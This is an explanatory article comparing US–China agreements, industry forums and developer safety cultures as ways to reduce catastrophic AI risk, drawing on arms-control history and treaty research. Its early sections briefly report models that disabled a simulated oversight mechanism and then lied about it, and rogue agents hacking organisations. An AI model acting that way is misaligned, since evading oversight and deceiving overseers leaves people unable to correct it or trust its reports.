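# Bilateral treaties, industry forums and safety cultures as ways to reduce catastrophic AI risk: how their effectiveness compares

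## Catastrophic AI risk and the three channels

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death, a lasting loss of human control, or harm on a similar scale. Three of the ways to reduce it depend on people holding each other to rules: agreements between two states, above all the United States and China; forums in which competing AI companies set rules for one another; and the safety cultures of the organisations that build AI systems. Nuclear power, chemicals, aviation and other older hazardous fields have used such channels for decades, but in AI they are a few years old at most.

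Lawmakers use a lower threshold for catastrophe. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the state's law on AI developers, defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than one billion dollars of property. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the system commits without meaningful human oversight, or the system's escape from the control of its developer or user.

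Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can do different kinds of tasks, such as writing text, writing code and operating a computer. A developer is a company or state body that trains frontier AI systems. During training, a program adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of internal numbers, to improve the model's output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

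Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Californian law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for AI treaties and finds that most also start from a compute threshold. Such a threshold works as a first filter because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can pose more risk. The thresholds in the treaty proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, so the strictest is a hundred-thousandth of California's. Any fixed threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, and a training threshold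 doesn't count that compute.

### Five pathways to a catastrophe

A developer could lose control of its own system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining it extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system must be able to undermine control, tend to use that ability, and be deployed where it can do harm. Models have undermined control on a small scale in laboratory tests. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it.

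Experts disagree sharply on how serious this danger is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will detect the danger in time. The *Report* found that the AI systems it examined could not cause a loss of control, but its evidence ends in December 2025. Since then, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, rogue agents (AI systems that act with little supervision) have tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully. The danger is likely to appear first inside a developer, because the leading companies run more capable systems internally than they sell.

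Outsiders can misuse an AI system even if its goals are sound. A criminal group or a hostile state may trick a model into helping with an attack, steal its weights, or copy its abilities. Those who steal or copy a model can use its capabilities without its developers' precautions. Copying has worried Washington most. The Los Angeles Times reported that in 2026 the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, which means training a cheaper model to imitate the answers of a better one. The office said the copyists deliberately strip out the safeguards, though it did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the practice.

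Competition can also lead developers to cut safety work. If a rival releases a similar model while a company still needs two months to test its own, the company may lose customers with each further week of testing, and the rival faces the same pressure with its next model. This is usually called a race to the bottom. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model by Stafford and colleagues (2022) in which investing in safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. In that model, the danger is especially high when competitors are closely matched. Governments feel competitive pressure too. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told the Los Angeles Times before a US–China summit in 2026 that almost no US policymakers supported formal talks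 with China on AI governance, because they saw a winner-take-all race.

An AI incident could escalate into a conflict between states. Suppose an agent being tested at an American company breaks into a Chinese power utility. Officials in Beijing see an intrusion from American servers, but they cannot tell whether it is a runaway experiment or an attack that Washington ordered, and they may have only hours to choose a response. Even if the intrusion did little damage, their response could be dangerous. A "red phone" for AI, over which one government could warn the other, is meant to reduce this risk.

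Finally, armed forces could let AI make decisions that people should make. The extreme example is nuclear command and control, where a system might mistake a sensor fault for an incoming strike and act before an officer could check. The United States and China agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of it. Laws on developers offer little protection here. California's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, excludes lawful activity by the federal government, according to the AGORA text.

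One pathway can lead to another. A developer that cuts its testing to keep up with a rival is more likely to miss signs that a system can evade control, and an escaped system could set off a crisis between states.

### The three channels

A bilateral agreement is any arrangement between two states, and it is a treaty only if it binds them under international law. A political statement creates no legal duty, but a government that ignores one loses trust and cooperation. What President Trump and President Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 looks, so far, like a political statement. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US Treasury secretary says the two leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points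 out that neither government has publicly explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments also still have to settle which operations count as major.

A multilateral agreement has more parties, and it too may be binding or not. The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI is a multilateral treaty. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), by contrast, is labelled a "diplomatic statement". Nine heads of state and government and nine companies signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised, among other things, common methods for evaluating frontier models and early warning of serious incidents. CeSIA, a French safety group, objected that the text lacks the power to compel compliance, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

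A more basic weakness is that the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed. By one count in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the United States produced 64.5% of notable AI models in 2024 and China 24.2%, so almost nine in ten came from within two governments' jurisdictions. This concentration is the main argument for a bilateral agreement, which needs only the two signatures that matter most. Its drawback is that it does not bind any other country.

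Scholefield and colleagues list three reasons why researchers want international rules on top of domestic ones. First, the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably require cooperation. Second, harm from AI crosses borders. Third, states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety. These reasons support cooperation between states, but they don't establish whether an agreement should be bilateral or include many states.

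An industry forum is a body in which competing firms share safety information, set standards or review one another. The existing example is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* shows that it works on standards for use across companies. A forum tries to change what its members do, whereas a lobby group, which may have the same members, tries to change what governments do. One organisation can do both, so its name is a poor guide to whether it is a forum. The useful test is whether membership obliges a firm to do anything it would not otherwise do.

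A regulator can use the law to impose duties on firms that never agreed to them, whereas a forum has only the authority its members give it. A plan from September 2026 would create a forum that resembles a regulator. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes a self-regulatory body modelled on the US regulator for brokers and investment firms. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, identifies that regulator as FINRA and notes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. They now intend to go ahead without it and hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Even if the new body closely follows FINRA, it will have no authority over developers that decline to join.

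Competition law also limits what industry forums can do. A regulator with the necessary powers can order every firm to delay a release, but competitors who agree on the same delay among themselves may break antitrust law. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a 2014 US federal policy statement on cybersecurity offers a useful model for sharing technical information about threats, but it does not necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development or the timing of releases, which are central to a race to the bottom. Current and former antitrust officials doubt that the companies need an exemption, and some of them think existing law already leaves room for genuine safety work.

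A safety culture is the set of shared priorities and habits that determine how an organisation treats danger when safety conflicts with other goals. It differs from a written safety policy. Twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025, and California now obliges large frontier developers to write, publish and follow one. A policy may require a team to finish certain tests before release. If a worrying result arrives the evening before the launch, culture affects whether the engineer reports it, whether her manager passes it on, and whether anyone then postpones the launch. A law can require the policy and punish false statements about it, but it has much less influence on how people respond to such a result. The developers that signed the Paris text recognised the importance of reporting lines that protect internal researchers, which are closer to culture than a list of tests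 is.

Safety culture is also domestic, in that it depends on a country's laws, professions and labour market. Law affects whether an employee who reports a danger has protection and an authority to turn to. A profession can give engineers duties that go beyond loyalty to an employer. The labour market matters because a researcher who could find another job within weeks has less to lose by objecting. All of this varies from country to country, so good habits at a company in San Francisco don't guarantee good habits at a laboratory in Hangzhou, and they don't guarantee them even at a neighbouring company. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, likewise treats domestic safety regulation and international agreements as separate problems.

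| Channel | Who acts | On whom | Sanction for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral agreement | Two governments | Each other and, through national law, the developers in each country | Protest, retaliation or withdrawal |
| Industry forum | Competing developers | The member firms | Criticism by peers, loss of shared information or expulsion |
| Safety culture | Managers and staff of one developer | Colleagues and superiors | Disapproval, discipline, refusal to approve a release, resignation or disclosure |

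Most of these sanctions also harm the party that uses them. A state that withdraws from an agreement also frees its rival from the agreement's limits, and a forum that expels a careless member can no longer see what that member does next. An employee who resigns in protest leaves the decision to the people who stayed.

### What exists at the end of 2026

There is no known binding treaty on AI between two states. The United States and China have reached political understandings on military AI and taken steps towards a channel for AI incidents. Developers have one forum in operation and another in preparation. The largest developers have written safety policies, but these are weak evidence of their safety cultures.

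Until 2026, comparisons of the three channels had to rely largely on analogies with other industries. Participants in the 2024 Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. The Trump administration then showed little interest in continuing the dialogue. Both governments changed course after Anthropic presented Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to break into computer systems. Officials told the newspaper that shared alarm over the model had revived the idea of an emergency channel. By November, Xi was telling Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Such a statement is easy to make, but China's negotiators had shown no interest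 in making one two years earlier.

The incidents with rogue agents put similar pressure on the companies. Six firms have signed an accord with the White House on internal controls. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they have promised an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

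## What it means for a channel to be effective

The six companies that signed the White House accord could all keep their promise to have internal safety teams and external auditors in place by the deadline without making anyone safer. A company that already had both would have changed nothing, and an auditor who never sees a developer's most capable internal models can do little about them.

Compliance is conduct that matches what an arrangement requires, whatever the reason for it. Depth is how much the arrangement requires its parties to change what they would otherwise have done. Effectiveness is how much the arrangement reduces risk compared with what would have happened without it. Full compliance does not guarantee effectiveness. According to *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), members of the International Whaling Convention kept fully to the quotas its commission set. The quotas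 were too high, and the whale population crashed. A rule can also be effective when people break it. For example, if drivers average ten miles an hour above a speed limit, the limit may still slow them down.

### Compliance and depth

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes assume that states tend to keep their treaties. They concede that nobody can prove this by counting, because it is unclear, for instance, how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they find the assumption plausible for three reasons. Governments have too little time to reconsider the pros and cons of every rule, so officials mostly follow existing rules. States negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and years of negotiation can change how they understand those interests. Officials also generally accept that the law binds them.

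Political scientists call this view the managerial school, because it treats breaches as problems to manage rather than punish. It holds that most breaches are not deliberate. The text may be ambiguous, a state may lack the means to comply, or the change may take time. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of those chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without help, so punishing them would have achieved little.

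A treaty can survive a deliberate breach. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory. American officials raised the matter for years and tied it to progress on later agreements. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar, and the treaty stayed in force throughout. Chayes and Chayes conclude that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance.

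Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties but argue that this may reflect how easy the treaties are to follow. They imagine a school board member who counts the mistakes at school concerts. Her district has cut rehearsals by 75% and a rival district has cut none, yet orchestras in both make few mistakes. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

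In a model of tariffs, two countries each begin with a tariff of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more, for a while, if it cheats and the other does not. This is a prisoners' dilemma. The fear of losing future cooperation can keep both countries from cheating, but as the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to grow too. If each period counts for 5% less than the one before, the threat of two periods of renewed high tariffs is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut. Even with the threat of permanently ending cooperation, the largest cut the two countries can sustain is about 37%.

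Several famous treaties look shallow by this standard. SALT II, a US–Soviet agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed the total number of weapons to grow by 50–70%. Most of the reductions in ozone-destroying emissions came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. The Washington Naval Treaty, signed between the world wars, required much more, and its members cheated. One Japanese cruiser, for example, exceeded its announced size by 20%.

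Both schools can cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. States then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks. These were expensive and reduced cargo space, but compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school credits transparency, since an inspector in port can check a tank far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a tanker without the right certificate, and that detention cost the operator some $20,000 a day.

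The managerial school's best reply is that shallow agreements can deepen. In 1985 the first ozone convention required only cooperation on research and policy. Two years later the Montreal Protocol set a 50% cut, and by 1990 its members had agreed to a complete phase-out. Downs and colleagues accept that this can happen without much enforcement if the incentive to cheat shrinks. They even say that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined.

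In frontier AI, the incentive to cheat on a deep agreement is large because a cheater could gain the lead that everyone else has given up. Keeping a shallow promise is therefore weak evidence that a party would keep a deep one. For instance, if neither Washington nor Beijing ever planned a major military operation without human involvement, both will easily keep their Shenzhen understanding, but that would show little about whether they would keep a limit on training.

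### Who joins, and why it matters

In a hypothetical world of 100 states, 60 would never build a nuclear weapon. Those 60 sign a treaty against nuclear weapons and the other 40 stay out. Ten of the 40 then build one. The treaty had no effect on who built weapons, since the same ten states would have built them without it. Yet the rate is zero among signatories and 25% among the rest, so signing seems to lower the risk by 25 percentage points. This difference is a selection effect. The states chose which group to be in, and their reasons for choosing also influenced whether they later built weapons.

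Suppose instead that 12 of the 60 signatories would have built a weapon and the treaty stopped all 12. An observer would record the same figures, zero and 25%, but the treaty prevented 12 of the 22 cases that would otherwise have occurred.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a real example of this problem. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Inspections and the threat of sanctions may have stopped some members, or most members may never have wanted the bomb. Members' own statements can't settle the matter, because a government that wants a weapon has good reason to deny it. Nobody can run a proper experiment either, because that would require assigning membership at random.

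Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) studied selection in a different field. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's agreement, governments promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. Earlier research had found that governments that accepted this duty were much less likely to restrict payments than those that had not. Von Stein modelled the decision to accept and the later conduct together, to allow for unmeasured influences on both. After this correction, the legal commitment seemed to have little effect of its own. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year, comparing similar countries, and found that the commitment did constrain governments. The disagreement is largely about how much unmeasured motives matter.

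In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu studied the NPT by comparing cases, each of which was one country in one year. They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty, given its circumstances, and then paired cases that looked alike except that one country was a member and the other was not. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that an estimated 1.14% of members pursue nuclear weapons in a given year, about a sixth of the 6.65% rate for non-members.

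CSIS considers this the most credible statistical answer so far, and an unmeasured factor would have to be quite strong to reverse it. But matching can account only for factors that researchers can measure, and governments hide their nuclear ambitions. Of the 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. So few states have nuclear weapons that reinterpreting one or two historical cases can also change a study's conclusion.

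Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a statistical study of child mortality and vaccination, notes that some governments ratify human rights treaties they don't intend to keep. They may want to join an international organisation or avoid criticism. If the worst offenders are the keenest to sign, a useful treaty can appear to do harm.

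Industry forums have the same problem, which also complicates studies of safety programmes in the chemical industry. Careful developers may be more willing to join a forum, or careless ones may join to improve their reputations. Companies don't join a safety culture the way they join a forum, but a rich company with excellent engineers may have both a good culture and few accidents without one causing the other.

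### What treaties achieve on average

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) looked for patterns across all kinds of treaties. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman says that his team spent ten years on the project and found 224 quantitative evaluations among 24,096 records from 11 databases. They combined the results of the 82 better studies statistically in a meta-analysis. The paper's title is its main finding, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. The exceptions were treaties on trade and finance, and treaties with enforcement mechanisms.

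Global Strategy Lab's *most existing international treaties do not work* describes a synthesis that converted each result into a Z-statistic to compare outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour. A Z-statistic divides an estimated effect by its margin of uncertainty, so a small effect measured precisely can score higher than a large one measured roughly. The synthesis is therefore better evidence of whether treaties had a detectable effect than of how large the effect was.

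The team found no measurable effects for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some of these treaties may have failed, but Global Strategy Lab says others have had too little rigorous study to show a benefit. One security treaty can also work even if security treaties show no effect on average, so the result does not contradict Fuhrmann and Lupu on the NPT. A later commentary in *Nature* by Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater supports the pessimistic reading for environmental treaties. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* summarises their complaint as many meetings and decisions with very little impact.

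The synthesis supports Downs and colleagues on enforcement. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, a commentary that draws on the synthesis, describes enforcement as the key feature that negotiators could change to make treaties more effective. The commentary also lends some support to the managerial school, because it says that successful treaties work through socialisation and shared norms rather than through long-term legal mechanisms alone.

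Selection also weakens the evidence on enforcement. States may accept penalties mainly when they already expect to comply or when cheating is easy to spot. Tariffs are public, but a developer can start a training run without telling anyone, so an enforcement clause that works in a trade agreement might do much less in an agreement on AI. The synthesis also covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it did not test bilateral agreements.

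### Why a quiet record says little

All of these studies depend on counting outcomes. Studies of the NPT had uncomfortably few to count, and frontier AI has had no catastrophe on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of control. Even a long period without one is weak evidence of safety.

Five developers operating for three years make 15 developer-years. If each developer-year independently carries a probability p of catastrophe, the chance that all 15 pass without one is (1 − p)¹⁵, which falls to 5% when p is about 18%. Fifteen developer-years without a catastrophe therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 18% on each developer's yearly risk. This bound is not an estimate, and the true risk may be far lower, but the record is too short to rule out any value below 18% at that confidence level. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe.

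An improvement is even harder to detect. If a forum halved the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, which would be a great success, the chance of 15 developer-years without a catastrophe would rise only from 86% to 93%. The absence of a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence that the forum had worked.

The calculation is also generous, because it treats each developer-year as a separate test of the same danger. Developers use similar methods and hire each other's staff, so they may share the same blind spots. Their models also become more capable each year, so a safe year with a weak model is poor evidence about a stronger one.

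### Near misses and audits

Researchers therefore look for proxies, which they can observe more often and hope will rise and fall with the real danger. Near misses are an obvious choice, but the official count depends on staff reporting them. Suppose a developer has 40 near misses a year and its staff report 10. The company then starts to protect people who speak up, the real number falls to 30, and staff report 24. The company is safer, but its official count has more than doubled. If staff were instead afraid to report, the count could fall even as the company became more dangerous. Staff surveys about safety also depend on candour.

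Common accidents may also have different causes from catastrophic ones. A developer could stop its agents from accidentally deleting customers' files and still learn nothing about whether a more capable model would try to escape the developer's control.

Audit findings depend on how hard the auditor looks and on who wrote the standard. An auditor who finds 30 faults may have been more thorough than one who finds three. Chayes and Chayes give an example from the Reagan administration's plans for missile defence in space. Congress wanted every test to stay within the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty, so the Defense Department set up a legal unit, nominally independent of the programme, to check each one. The unit applied its rules conscientiously and was satisfied that the tests complied. But the rules were secret, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and some of the design limits they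 relied on were not necessarily visible to outsiders. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. A clean audit of an AI developer should be treated with similar caution if the developer chose both the auditor and the criteria.

A proxy is more reliable when people understand why it is linked to the danger. For example, a tanker with separate ballast tanks doesn't need to fill its oil tanks with seawater, so it has less oily water to dump. Few measures of AI safety are linked this directly to a catastrophe.

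### Four factors for comparing channels

Nobody can measure a channel's effect on catastrophic AI risk directly, so it helps to divide the effect into four factors and judge each separately. Each factor is normally a share between 0 and 1, but the third is negative if the channel makes matters worse.

| Factor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Coverage (C) | The share of the risk that comes from the actors and activities the channel reaches |
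| Arrival in time (T) | The share of that risk that still lies ahead when the channel begins to work |
| Reduction if followed (R) | The share of the remaining risk that the channel would remove if everyone followed it |
| Survival (S) | The share of that reduction that is left after cheating and decay |

The share of the total risk that the channel removes is then C × T × R × S. Suppose an agreement covers 90% of the risk and starts when half of it still lies ahead. If everyone followed the agreement, it would remove 40% of the covered risk still ahead, and 60% of that benefit survives. The agreement therefore removes 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 11%, of the total risk. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how quickly moderate weaknesses compound. Even a channel that scored 0.8 on every factor would remove only 41% of the risk.

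Compliance affects only the last factor. Depth affects R, because a reduction counts only if it goes beyond what the parties would have done anyway. An agreement that requires nothing new has an R of zero, even if its parties comply fully. R can also be negative, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues, where investment in safety can raise the overall risk.

Improving one factor can also worsen another. A deeper agreement has a higher R, but it makes cheating more tempting and so tends to lower S. It may also reduce coverage. Downs and colleagues observe that many deeply cooperative arrangements have few members, but say they do not know whether states must choose between depth and breadth. Chayes and Chayes note that wanting to include everyone often leads negotiators to begin with modest demands. Ambitious negotiations can also take too long. The United Nations talks on the law of the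 sea lasted more than ten years, and then the United States, which had sponsored them, rejected the result.

Coverage and arrival are easier to judge than the other two factors, because membership lists and starting dates are usually public. Estimates of R and S have to draw on experience in other fields and can vary widely. If R and S could each plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.8, their product could be between 0.04 and 0.64, a sixteenfold range.

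## What bilateral agreements have achieved between rivals

Some agreements between rivals, which diplomats call confidence-building measures, help each side warn the other or avoid accidents without limiting the weapons either may build. Others limit what each side may build or deploy.

Advance warning makes an event easier to interpret. If Moscow tells Washington about a missile test a day ahead, the American officer who sees the launch doesn't have to guess whether it is an attack. A known limit on missiles gives both sides less reason to build more. A government that can't tell how many missiles its rival will have in five years tends to prepare for the worst, which alarms the rival. Fear of losing the rival's restraint and other governments' trust discourages cheating.

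*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) finds that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries to announce missile launches have been durable and successful. When Russia suspended its participation in its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would still send launch notices under a 1988 agreement. Such agreements can be effective even though they require little of each side, because neither side can set up an exchange of warnings alone.

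### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had to bargain through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours to arrive. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes how Kennedy's advisers received contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what the Soviets wanted. The two governments had discussed a direct line before the crisis but did not sign the hotline agreement until eight months after it.

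The 1963 hotline agreement between Washington and Moscow required a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as backup, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. It did not provide a telephone. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) explains that officials preferred written messages because a hasty remark, an emotional outburst or a bad translation on the telephone could make a crisis worse.

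The United States or the Soviet Union used the hotline in 11 known episodes during the Cold War, but scholars have ready access to the messages from only one, the Six-Day War of June 1967. The United States supported Israel in that war, and the Soviet Union supported Egypt and Syria. Neither side used the hotline during the more than three weeks of rising tension before the war. Once it began, President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages in six days.

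Some of these messages did what the designers had hoped. Johnson complained that the Soviet press was accusing American forces of joining the fighting. American diplomats had already made the same complaint, with little effect. After Johnson's message, Moscow checked with its own ships in the Mediterranean, which reported no American involvement, and the Soviet press dropped the charge. When Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, on 8 June, Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline, and Kosygin passed the information to Egypt.

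Two days later Kosygin used the same line to warn that the Soviet Union would take any necessary action, including military action, unless Israel stopped fighting within hours. Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast but made no counter-threat in his replies. The two men exchanged six messages in little more than three hours. The crisis then eased, partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

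The hotline's speed also had a drawback. Moscow told an intelligence officer to find out informally, over lunch with an American official, how Washington would respond if Soviet forces intervened. By the time they met, the answer could no longer influence the leaders' exchange. Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiation, especially when ordinary diplomacy can't keep up with it.

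The evidence suggests that the hotline helped clear up specific misunderstandings, but leaders could use it to send threats just as quickly. Nobody can show that it prevented a war. Miller considers it an insurance policy worth having, though he cites a 1991 warning that the line would probably fail during a nuclear exchange, when leaders would need it to stop the fighting.

### Rules for ships and aircraft

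American and Soviet forces harassed each other at sea throughout the 1960s. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes by the aircraft carrier USS *Essex*, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required ships to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and refrain from simulated attacks, and it barred pilots from performing aerobatics over the other side's ships (Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two navies also promised to give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, exchange information about incidents through naval attachés, and meet every year to review the agreement.

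Within two years of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40, according to a figure Pedrozo takes from an earlier article. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. But relations between the two countries were also warming in 1972, so their navies might have become more careful even without the agreement.

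The early 1980s are a better test because relations were much worse. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes a series of incidents around the USS *Harlan County* in April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Some American officials considered postponing that year's review. A legal adviser objected that the review was the very place for the United States to seek redress, and the delegation went to Moscow in May as planned.

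In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that a pattern of Soviet harassment stopped after Americans raised it at a review. He said the Americans had also changed how their pilots approached Soviet bombers after Soviet officers expressed concern. Lehman's account gives only the American side, but it links specific complaints to specific changes, which the annual count of incidents cannot do.

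The agreement applied only on the high seas. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships in disputed waters off Crimea, where the rules were unclear, according to an Air University review of Winkler's book. Zhang argues more broadly in *Beyond Competition* that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing the tension behind it. Even if he is right, the change was valuable, because ships that shadow each other at a safe distance are less likely to start a war by accident. The US and Russian navies were still holding their annual consultations in May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021).

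### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States and China set up a similar hotline and maritime safety agreement in 1998. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the maritime agreement borrowed many provisions from the U.S.-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement, including annual consultations, but left out the special signalling system that American and Soviet ships used. The two countries' defence ministries opened a telephone line between them in 2008.

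The first serious test came on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan with a crew of 24, whom China held for 11 days. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, needed almost half a day to find someone at the Chinese Foreign Ministry who would talk to him. An analyst quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* said that President Bush tried and failed 12 times to reach President Jiang Zemin.

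American accounts differ on why nobody answered. ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), a collection of diplomats' memories, gives partly practical reasons: it was a Sunday, many senior leaders were out of town planting trees for Arbor Day, and the government apparently had no operations centre open around the clock. In The Wire China's *Eleven Days*, Prueher recalls that the ministry was not accepting American calls. The difference matters when designing a new line, because a duty officer could solve a staffing problem, but no equipment can help if the other government has decided not to answer.

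In 2023, after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China declined a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to his counterpart. Its defence ministry said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. David Sedney, who had negotiated the military communications system for the United States, told Fortune (2023) that Chinese staff would answer test calls and holiday greetings, but when anything sensitive came up they would promise to check with their leaders, and then nothing would happen.

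The United States and China also disagree about what should happen at sea. Pedrozo, a retired navy lawyer who opposed a US–China version of the Incidents at Sea agreement, points out that Washington and Moscow both wanted free access to the world's oceans. China, by contrast, objects to American surveillance near its coast, so it has less interest in making that surveillance safer. The ships involved are also often civilian, and rules that bound only the two navies would not cover them. In 2009, two cargo ships directed by Chinese government vessels tried to snag a cable towed by the USNS *Impeccable* and then stopped in its path.

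Communication lines between rivals work when both sides need them every day. American and Russian air operations centres used one as often as ten or twelve times a day to keep their aircraft apart over Syria, according to press reports that Miller cites. If officials use a line only in emergencies, they have to decide in the middle of a dispute whether answering would look weak. A line for AI incidents could have the same problem.

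### Treaties that limited weapons

The treaties below demanded more than an exchange of information. All except the Biological Weapons Convention were bilateral.

| Treaty | Main limit | Checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | 200 missile-defence interceptors each, later 100 | Satellites and other national intelligence | US withdrawal in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Satellites, and inspections until 2001 | US withdrawal in 2019 |
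| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads each, under the treaty's counting rules | Satellites, inspections and data exchanges | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads each | Satellites and data exchanges, and inspections until 2020 | Expired in 2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No biological weapons | No inspections | In force, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it |

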